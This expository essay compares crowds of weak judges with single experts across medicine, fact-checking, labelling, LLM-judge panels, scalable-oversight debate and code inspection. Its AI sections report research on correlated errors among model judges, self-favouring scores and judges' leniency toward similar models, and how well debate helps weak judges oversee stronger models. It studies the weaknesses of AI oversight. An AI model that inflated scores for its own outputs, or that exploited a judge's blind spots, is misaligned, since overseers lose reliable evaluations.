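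An earlier mammogram study by some of the same researchers had unusually good ground truth because the records showed which patients had cancer. About a hundred radiologists had judged the images, and Medical Xpress (2015) reports that combining five independent assessments was enough to outperform the best radiologist in the group.

### Mixed groups of doctors and AI models

Two equally accurate members may fail on different cases, so what a new member adds to a group depends on more than its accuracy. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project. They gave five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the same text that doctors had seen.

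Software first translated the answers into a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as one diagnosis. It then gave each diagnosis points for its rank, as Barnett and colleagues had done, but multiplied the points by a weight for each source before adding them up. Each model had its own weight, while the doctors shared one because many of them attempted only a few cases. The researchers set the weights using one fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest.

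Four of the five models beat the average doctor, and the five models combined beat 85% of the doctors. Adding a single doctor to the models still improved the result. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. The models agreed with each other more than with the doctors, and the difference was largest when the models and the doctors were both wrong.

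The prompts asked every model for five diagnoses, while a doctor could stop at one, so the models had an advantage when a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top five counted. The correct answers were again expert opinion, although a board of doctors had approved them before anyone attempted the cases. Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in a clinic, because the platform's editors may choose cases that are educationally interesting.

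Much stronger models have since replaced the five in this study. A doctor probably adds less to the newer models, since the best of the five gained the least from human help. How much less depends on whether doctors still catch what the newer models miss.

### Laypeople against fact-checkers

In fact-checking, the two groups differed greatly in both training and working conditions. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 news articles that Facebook's software had selected for possible fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article online for up to half an hour. The 1,128 American online workers rated 20 articles each after reading only the headline and opening lines, which took them about 36 seconds per article. Half the workers also saw the publisher's name.

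The three professional fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49% of articles, and the average correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy scores was 0.62. Allen and colleagues used this correlation as the standard for the crowd. The average score of eight laypeople who saw the publisher correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score, and that of twelve who didn't see it correlated at 0.57. Neither figure differs significantly from 0.62. With 22 laypeople who saw the publisher, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly above the standard. Each group of laypeople had equal numbers from each side of politics.

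This comparison is too generous to the crowd. It measures laypeople against the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than the individual scores behind the 0.62. If the three fact-checkers' scores vary equally, a fourth of the same quality would have a correlation with their average of

0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) = 0.72.

By that standard, even 22 laypeople do somewhat worse than one professional. Allen and colleagues also had four journalists rate the same articles, and the journalists' average rating correlated at 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average.

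The laypeople had far less information than the fact-checkers, since they read only the opening of each article. Ten of them together spent about six minutes on an article, at a cost of roughly 90 cents, which makes a crowd attractive for deciding which articles a professional should look at first. Given one article that most fact-checkers called true and one that they did not, 26 laypeople who saw the publisher rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The crowd did better when the fact-checkers were unanimous than when they were split. Since the fact-checkers' verdicts were the only standard, the study can't show how often the crowd was right and the professionals wrong.

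According to *Trust the crowd*, Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its expert fact-checking programme with Community Notes, a system X already used. Users choose which posts to correct, and a correction appears once a diverse group of users agrees that it is helpful. Allen and colleagues instead assigned articles at random, and they warn that organised groups may find it easier to manipulate a system in which people choose what to rate.

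### Crowd workers as labellers

Researchers replaced experts with several low-paid workers in the early years of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) had ten workers rate each of 100 headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall. They calculated how many workers' ratings they had to combine before the average agreed with a panel of experts as well as another expert did.

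On average, it took four non-expert workers to match one expert, but the number varied widely by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers did not match one expert.

Expert judgments were treated as the correct answers here too, and in another of the study's tasks one of them was wrong. Workers chose which sense of the word "president" a text used, and their majority disagreed with the official label on one of 177 examples. That label classified the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and the workers had voted nine to one against it.

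Snow and colleagues also tested workers on items with known answers and weighted each worker's votes by their accuracy. Workers who guessed at random got no weight, and votes from those who were reliably wrong counted in reverse. This weighting raised accuracy by about four points on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The 7,000 headline ratings cost two dollars at 2008 prices. Language models now do much of this simple labelling. Crowd workers can also pass the question to a chatbot, and if ten of them use the same one, their answers are closer to a single opinion.

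### When most of the crowd makes the same mistake

Adding people to a majority vote makes it less accurate on a yes-or-no question that most of them get wrong, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) reports this effect among art professionals who judged whether modern works were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of judging correctly, but the majority of the panel was right only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, so this shared knowledge was counted once for every voter.

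To correct for this, Prelec and colleagues ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be in the minority. "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than predicted and "no" gets more, so the method picks "no".

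Weighting votes by confidence can't always do this. To prove it, Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions on which perfectly rational people would cast the same votes with the same confidence, although the right answers differ. In the model, people know how the votes would split if the answer were yes and how they would split if it were no, but not which is the case. On the Philadelphia question, 20 in 21 would vote yes if that were right, and two in three if it were wrong. On a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the shares are two in three and one in six. The starting odds also differ between the questions, in a way that makes the voters equally confident on both:

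| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two questions, and they give the right answer to both.

With real people, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that votes would split almost evenly, so the method had few chances to overturn a majority. These tests compared ways of counting a crowd's votes and did not compare the crowd with an outside expert.

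A committee can use the method on a single question without any record of its members' past accuracy. Members need to be able to roughly predict each other's verdicts, and a minority must know something the others don't. If nobody has the missing fact, the method fails like any other vote. A member can also try to manipulate the result by predicting few votes for the option they want to win. On art prices, the method lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from half to about a quarter, which is similar to the quorums that suit weak reviewers.

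### Small crowds chosen by track record

If past accuracy is known, a committee can leave out its weaker members. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, propose ranking people by their record and averaging the judgments of the top few, usually three to six. They tested this on 31,700 laboratory estimates of quantities such as distances and prices, and on about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The judgments were scored against measured quantities or later economic figures, so the scoring didn't depend on expert opinion. The small crowd was almost always more accurate than the top-ranked individual, and often more accurate than the whole crowd.

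One reason is that past success does not reliably identify the best forecaster. In the second half of 2005, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel. His forecasts of growth and inflation for the next six months ranked 34th and 32nd. Selecting a small crowd only requires a ranking that picks out the better forecasters, which is easier than finding the best one.

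The best individual can still be more accurate than the group average when the ranking is certain and the gaps in skill are large. Mannes and colleagues describe five people who forecast attendance at film screenings, with typical errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. If their errors are independent and fall equally often on either side of the truth, the average of all five is typically off by about 15 and the average of the best two by about 11, compared with 10 for the best forecaster alone. Most people underestimate how accurate even the full average is. Of 96 adults the researchers asked, 67 expected it to be off by 30.

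Ranking people requires past judgments with known outcomes, which a committee reviewing a new kind of work won't have. According to the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll intends the method for choosing among 30 to 100 people. Selecting the best judges also can't remove an error they share.

Selecting reviewers may save labour even when it doesn't improve the final result. Allen and colleagues found that restricting their crowd to people with above-average political knowledge did not significantly improve the results of a group of 26, but it roughly halved the number of laypeople needed to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement.

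## Panels of AI judges and the errors they share

AI developers often have one language model grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Developers usually pick the strongest model they can afford as the judge. A panel of cheaper models could replace it if their mistakes differed enough to cancel out. Researchers can test whether they do by giving many models the same questions.

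### The 2024 jury proposal

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed such a panel in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Their jury had three small models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared it with GPT-4, the usual judge at the time. In the main test, each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The jury decided by majority vote.

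On the Natural Questions dataset, the jury agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4. The jury also agreed with annotators more closely than GPT-4 did on two other datasets, and it cost less than a seventh as much.

But GPT-4 was a poor choice of expert for this task. A simple program that looked for the reference answer inside the response outscored it, with a kappa of 0.65. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was bringing in outside knowledge when it only had to compare two answers, and an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.73. Each of the three jurors, working alone, also beat GPT-4's original score. Haiku reached 0.75 on Natural Questions and did slightly better than the whole jury on HotpotQA. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing GPT-4 rather than from pooling the jurors' verdicts.

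The jury had a clearer advantage in reducing favouritism. On one set of questions, each model that also served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself. In a jury of models from three companies, the other two jurors dilute the bias of the one grading itself.

### Panels against the best single judge

Later studies compared panels with their best member. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more likely of two explanations. A hundred people labelled each item in these three tests, and the most common label counted as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses.

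*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models, each with at most 14 billion parameters. The models were given the correct answers and marked solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. The study then formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges.

| Study | Task | Panel correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
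| Kohli | SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli | AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli | RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Laddha and colleagues | Marking solutions (best of ten juries) | 89.61% | 89.55% |

Both of the panels' wins are small enough to be due to chance. The jury in the last row is also the best of ten, and the worst scored 88.82%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly reports that no jury using the median of its members' scores clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any panel tested.

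However, a user can identify the best judge only by testing the candidates on items with known answers. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. In the laboratory experiments, human groups also usually beat their average member but not their best one.

Weak members outvoting a strong one can't explain all of these results. Among doctors, groups beat their best member when the members were similarly accurate. Laddha and colleagues' five best judges were within about 1.3 points of each other, but their juries gained almost nothing because the judges mostly made the same mistakes.

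### How researchers measure shared errors

Two accurate judges agree often because both are usually right, so their agreement rate is a poor measure of how often they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counting how often the two chose the same wrong option.

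One of their datasets, from a leaderboard called Helm, has 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, run by the company HuggingFace, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Pairs agreed on 42.3% of their joint errors, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

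Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance on these questions. The figures therefore don't show how much of the overlap is specific to language models, but the overlap weakens a panel whatever the cause.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and subtract the agreement that the models' accuracy would produce anyway:

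similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%. When both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance, which adds 3%, so their expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, they exceed the expected agreement by 24 points out of a possible 48, so their similarity is 0.5. As with kappa, 0 means they agree only as often as expected, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it treats a 51–49 preference as nearly undecided.

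Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 5 points more often for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy.

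Shared errors also make a judge too lenient with models that resemble it. If the judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The correlation between a judge's score for a model and the similarity between judge and model averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models are also more similar to a good judge, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

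### From a correlation to a number of judges

The formula for the effective number of judges needs the correlation between their errors, so neither Kim and colleagues' agreement rate nor CAPA can be used in it directly. Kohli calculated this correlation by recording a 1 whenever a judge was wrong on an item and a 0 whenever it was right, then correlating these records for every pair of judges. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges are equivalent to only 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. Five judges with the same correlation are equivalent to 1.95, and the upper limit for any number of judges is about 2.6. Halving the correlation would help more than adding any number of judges, because it would raise the figure for the nine judges to about 3.5.

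Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a much larger panel, of 32 judges, on the same three collections of labelled items. The panel was equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. The researchers also measured how well it reproduced the spread of human opinion, such as 60% of people choosing one label and 40% another. On that measure, it did about as well as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people, depending on the collection.

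Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the hundred people were split, and a model that disagrees with a narrow majority may not be wrong. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. Ten simulated human annotators, drawn from the recorded labels, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the full collections.

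Because the judges share errors, a unanimous verdict is much less reassuring than it looks. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (about one in eleven) were wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports an even closer overlap. On 82 of the 83 items that a separate decision model called Jev got wrong with high confidence, the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking the claim against outside evidence, rather than asking more judges, when a panel's acceptance looks risky.

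### Vendors, prompts and roles

Using judges from different companies reduces the overlap in their errors only slightly. Among Kohli's judges, the correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 on average for models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges, equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. Seven judges with the average correlation would be equivalent to 2.09.

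Kohli also reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' output more random. The panel's value stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, possibly because similar reasoning led them to the same mistakes. In each test, however, all nine judges got the same new prompt, so giving each judge a different prompt might still reduce the overlap more.

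The evidence on roles is indirect. Laddha and colleagues told judges to be strict, lenient or focused on logic, among other roles, and measured their accuracy. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B varied by only 0.08 points across six roles when it gave quick verdicts. The roles could have changed which items it got wrong without changing the total, but such a small range suggests that they had little effect. Roles affected weaker judges more, often for the worse. The lenient role lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10 points. A role that makes a judge accept wrong answers adds variety, but it doesn't help a panel. Telling reviewers to look for different kinds of flaw differs from assigning these roles because it divides the work.

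Choosing panel members by their measured errors helps a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members of each. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and their diversity, on the study's measure, by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. A strong judge that repeats the others' mistakes can therefore help a panel less than a mediocre one that makes different mistakes. Choosing members this way requires items with known answers, which can also be used to find the best single judge.

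### When weighting the judges helps

The most favourable result for weak judges comes from Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Their system, Weaver, has a model write many answers to each question, then picks one using a weighted combination of judges' scores. They drew on 33 judges, including models trained specifically to score answers. When they used the correct answers to set the weights, they picked a right answer up to 11.2 percentage points more often than with a plain average.

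Weaver needs very few known correct answers because it estimates each judge's accuracy largely from how often the judges agree with one another. It drops judges that seem unreliable. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7%, about the same as the much stronger model o3-mini. This result compares two ways of producing answers, so it doesn't show that the weak judges would grade as well as a stronger judge.

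Weighting helped Kohli's panel far less. Weighting judges by accuracy raised the MNLI result by only 0.2 points, even with access to the correct answers. This is probably because weighting mainly reduces the influence of bad judges, and Kohli's judges were all of similar quality. Their error rates were between 28% and 36%, whereas the success rates of Saad-Falcon and colleagues' judges differed by up to 37.5 points. Estimating accuracy from agreement can also mislead, because two judges that share errors will agree with each other and look more accurate than they are.

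### Debate between weak judges

In tests by Laddha and colleagues, no debate between three small models did as well as its strongest member alone, though exchanging arguments might correct errors that a vote would preserve. The models gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. The best debate, between three copies of Qwen3-4B, was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a single copy. The best debate between different models was 3.3 percentage points less accurate than its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues think that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the models little to discuss, so a judge that was right can switch to another's confident wrong verdict.

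### Stronger models arguing before a weak judge

Another approach keeps the weak judge but has stronger models argue in front of it. It comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In Geoffrey Irving and colleagues' original 2018 proposal, two models defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

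*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a cooperative alternative, disagreement resolution. The experiments used difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models, the consultants, had given different answers, one of them correct. In debate, each consultant had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In disagreement resolution, the consultants looked for the specific premise or step on which they differed, and after each round, each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weak judge, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then read the exchange and answered the question. As a further comparison, the judge read separate arguments from both consultants, who did not interact.

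| Percentage of questions answered correctly | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| Separate arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 |
| Better consultant alone | 64.4 | 64.9 |

Over both pairs, disagreement resolution averaged 62.1% and debate 49.2%. One of the two answers was always right, so random guessing would score 50%, which means debate gave these judges no useful help in choosing. Disagreement resolution's average was still below the better consultant's 64.6%.

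The benefit of disagreement resolution also depended on the judge. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, added GPT-4 as a third judge, and ranked the judges by how well they did unaided. The weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher on average with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger groups scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. Each average covers only three sets of questions and one pair of consultants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

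The pattern makes sense because the judge has little to decide in disagreement resolution. The consultants nearly always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the judge's strength had little effect. The risk is that the consultants agree on the wrong answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude alone was right 64% of the time, but after its discussions with GPT-4o the judges were right only 38% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the consultants are honest, so their results don't show what would happen if a consultant tried to mislead.

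### One critique from a better checker

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used debate to produce reward labels, the right-or-wrong verdicts that developers can use to train a model. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge then labelled the solution. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

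Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved the labels for three of the five pairs of strong model and judge, and made no measurable difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions rose by about 14 to 16 points, although a simpler prompt halved one of the gains to 7 points. The judges mainly became less likely to approve wrong solutions.

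In the three successful pairs, the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did when the judge saw only the solution. The judges also tested the critic's claims, for example by working through a counterexample. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less when they had a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, especially as the successful pairs were also the most capable.

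The critic's first statement produced nearly all the benefit. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference for the successful pairs, and the judges gave the same verdict with or without the extra rounds in 94% to 99% of cases.

These gains seem to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that debate did worse than separate arguments. One probable reason is that their debaters could not change sides, so one of them always had to defend a wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree, so its disagreement was informative. The tasks also differed. A judge can test a program on a particular input, or a puzzle rule on the examples provided, but a small model can't check a claim in graduate-level chemistry if it doesn't know the chemistry. In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, the right answer was more demonstrable in Elasky and colleagues' study. Since the models, tasks and rules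 all differed between the two studies, neither can show which difference mattered most.

In both studies, debate depended on a judge able to check the arguments. Jiang and colleagues' stronger judges did better with debate than with disagreement resolution, and Elasky and colleagues' least capable judge, Qwen3-4B, gained nothing from a critic. The accuracy also came mostly from the stronger models. Elasky and colleagues' successful judges scored within 3 points of their critics, and Jiang and colleagues' judges simply accepted what the consultants had agreed on. A weak judge can therefore approach the accuracy of a stronger adviser, but these experiments give little reason to expect that several weak judges could replace the adviser.

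## Human code review: teams, pairs and lone inspectors

Programmers have reviewed each other's code in groups for decades, often using some version of inspection, a procedure that Michael Fagan of IBM described in 1976. Several reviewers first read the code separately and note anything that looks wrong, a stage called preparation. They then meet the author, go through the code together and agree on a list of defects for the author to fix.

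Extra reviewers could help during individual review, where their combined notes may cover more defects, or in the meeting, where the group may find defects that nobody had noted. Reviewers write down what they find before they meet, so researchers can measure the two effects separately.

### Two reviewers against four

Some of the best evidence on team size comes from Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for telephone switch software. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) followed 88 inspections of the compiler's code over 18 months. The researchers drew reviewers at random from a pool of 11 developers, all with at least five years at the company, though few knew C++ very well. They also randomly assigned each piece of code to a team of one, two or four reviewers, or to two separate teams of one or two reviewers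 each. In some of the two-team inspections, the code's author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team began.

Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the researchers compared the number found per thousand lines. They counted only defects that affected how the program worked and left out complaints about style.

Teams of two found more defects than lone reviewers, but neither teams of four nor two separate pairs found more than one pair did. The median inspection took 22 hours of labour per thousand lines, and inspections with more reviewers took longer in total labour. Porter and colleagues concluded that Lucent could cut its standard team from four reviewers to two and save labour without missing more defects.

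The result for lone reviewers comes from only seven inspections. The researchers had promised the developers they would end any arrangement that put the project at risk, and early in 1995 they stopped using single reviewers because they found too few defects.

The result for teams of four is harder to explain, because the reviewers rarely found the same defects. In both pairs and teams of four, the median share of defects that more than one person noted in preparation was zero. People in teams of four also found about as many defects each as people in pairs. Reviewers found about 70% of defects in preparation and the rest at the meeting. Doubling the number of reviewers should double the number of defects found in preparation, so a team of four should have found about 1.7 times as many defects as a pair.

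Porter and colleagues suspect that the larger meetings lost some of this gain. Meetings rejected about 26% of the issues reviewers had noted, and teams of four rejected a larger share than pairs. Some of the rejected issues may have been real defects. But this can't be the whole explanation, because two separate pairs, each with its own small meeting, did no better than one pair.

Chance may also have played a part, since only 13 inspections used a team of four. A typical piece of code had about 300 lines, so at the median rate of 12 defects per thousand lines, an inspection would find three or four. Such small counts vary a lot from one piece of code to the next, and reviewers who find one or two defects each can easily have none in common. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the third and fourth reviewers added less than expected, but weak evidence that they added nothing.

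### Who reviews and how many

The inspections differed widely in how many defects they found, even when the teams were the same size. In a follow-up analysis, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, looked for the causes. About half of the variation depended on the size of the code, which part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether either of two particular reviewers, B and F, took part. Team size, the number of teams and repairs between inspections together explained only 3%, according to Porter and Votta, in *What Makes Inspections Work?*

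The 50% figure overstates how much the choice of reviewers matters because it includes the effects of the code's size and function, which accounted for more of the variation than the two reviewers did. Longer code usually contains more defects, whoever reads it. The researchers also chose these factors from a longer list because they best fitted the 88 inspections, and choosing factors this way tends to exaggerate how much a model explains. Even so, the presence of reviewers B and F accounted for more than eight times as much variation as the three features of team structure combined.

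The analysis also weakens the case that two reviewers beat one. Reviewer F, whose presence mattered in every model the researchers fitted, never did a single-reviewer inspection. The lone reviewers may have done badly partly because they did not include F, one of the most influential people in the pool.

Sauer and colleagues (2000), in *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews*, reached a similar view from theory. Using the psychology of group performance, they argued that the number of defects a review finds depends mainly on individual expertise at the task. Their article proposes a research programme and reports no new experiment, but the Lucent data fit their view. Their view also agrees with Steiner's account of disjunctive tasks, in which the best member's ability limits the group.

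Managers can't easily identify this expertise from a CV. Lucent's reviewers had similar backgrounds and had all been trained in inspection, yet they behaved very differently. Two raised few issues of any kind, two raised many, most of which were rejected in meetings, and two mostly raised points of style and maintenance.

Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form. None of the 30 found all seven, and here too the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Certifying the application as secure would have required finding every vulnerability, so any of the 30 working alone would have failed at that task.

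Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities in that experiment also tended to report more false ones. So some of the apparent difference in skill was probably a difference in how sure people needed to be before reporting a vulnerability. A manager who ranks reviewers only by the real vulnerabilities they find may choose those who simply report the most. A fairer test would give candidates code with known vulnerabilities and count their false alarms as well.

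An "expert" chosen by seniority may therefore be no better than the members of the committee they are compared with. All the reviewers in Lucent's experiment came from one pool, so the experiment can't show how a team of weaker reviewers compares with a real specialist. It does suggest that replacing an average reviewer with an excellent one can matter more than adding two average ones.

### What a meeting adds

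At Lucent, 30% of defects first came up at meetings, which seems a strong argument for holding them. Porter and colleagues cite earlier estimates of about 25%, from Watts Humphrey, a writer on software management, and about 5%, from Lawrence Votta's study of 50 design inspections.

A meeting can also lose defects, when a reviewer is talked out of a correct objection or forgets what the problem was. The Lucent experiment could not measure these losses, since nobody knew how many of the rejected issues were real. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, avoided this problem by using documents whose faults they had already listed. Their 18 reviewers, all professional developers at Lucent, worked in teams of three on two software specifications, which set out what a program must do. One, for a car's cruise control, had 26 known faults, and the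 other, for a water-level monitoring system, had 42.

On average, meetings added 5.0% of the known faults and lost 6.7% that at least one member had already written down. Among 48 graduate students who did the same exercise, meetings added 3.9% and lost 7.2%. Neither group gained overall, but the net losses were too small to distinguish from zero.

The 5.0% looks much smaller than the 30% in the compiler project partly because it is a share of all known faults, including those nobody found. The professional teams reported only about a quarter of the known faults, and meetings contributed roughly a fifth of the faults those teams reported.

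Even a meeting with a net gain might be a poor use of time, because the reviewers could have spent that time reading. *What Makes Inspections Work?* describes an experiment that tested this with 21 graduate students and 27 professionals. It compared three ways of working in two phases:

- Reviewers read the document to become familiar with it, then looked for faults together in a meeting.
- Reviewers looked for faults separately, then met to combine their lists and find more.
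- Reviewers looked for faults separately, then did so again, still separately.

The third method found the most faults. Its first phase was identical to the second method's and did no better, so its advantage came entirely from the second phase, in which a second separate reading found more new faults than a meeting did. The two methods with meetings did not differ significantly.

Other researchers got similar results. Philip Johnson had run a separate experiment on meetings, and when Porter and Johnson (1997) reanalysed both sets of data in the same way in *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, they found many striking similarities. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* reports that, for 31 teams inspecting a requirements document, the members' combined notes from before the meeting contained more real defects of every class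 than the team's final list. Nominal groups have the same advantage in brainstorming.

The 31 teams gained more from their meetings when they put more effort into them. A longer meeting may give people time to build on each other's ideas. Finding more defects could also make a meeting longer, since the team has more to discuss. Porter and colleagues left meeting length out of their follow-up model for this reason.

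Meetings do better at removing false alarms. *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection* (2004) reports an experiment in which 54 students inspected software designs. Teams that met found fewer defects than people who worked separately and had their lists combined, but also reported fewer false ones. A meeting acts partly like a stricter voting rule, because reviewers have to convince each other that an issue is real, and the team drops some correct objections along with the wrong ones.

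### One kind of fault for each reviewer

In a typical inspection, every reviewer looks for every kind of defect. Porter, Votta and Victor Basili suspected that this leads reviewers to duplicate each other's work and overlook the same defects. In their alternative, each member of a three-person team searched for one class of defect. Some of the 48 students and 18 professionals whose meetings are described above worked this way.

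Some teams had only a general list of fault types to guide them. Others used a checklist of questions, such as whether the document clearly defined all interfaces. In the remaining teams, each reviewer followed a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. One reviewer looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions. All reviewers had two hours to read.

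Scenarios raised the share of known faults found from 21% to 38% for professional teams and from 35% to 51% for student teams. The checklist, which was standard industry practice, was no better than no guidance.

Dividing the search could easily have failed, as a rough calculation shows. If three independent reviewers together find 21% of faults, each finds only about 8%. If each class of fault instead goes to one specialist and the other two reviewers ignore it, the specialist must find 21% of that class just to match the original team, nearly three times the share each reviewer found before.

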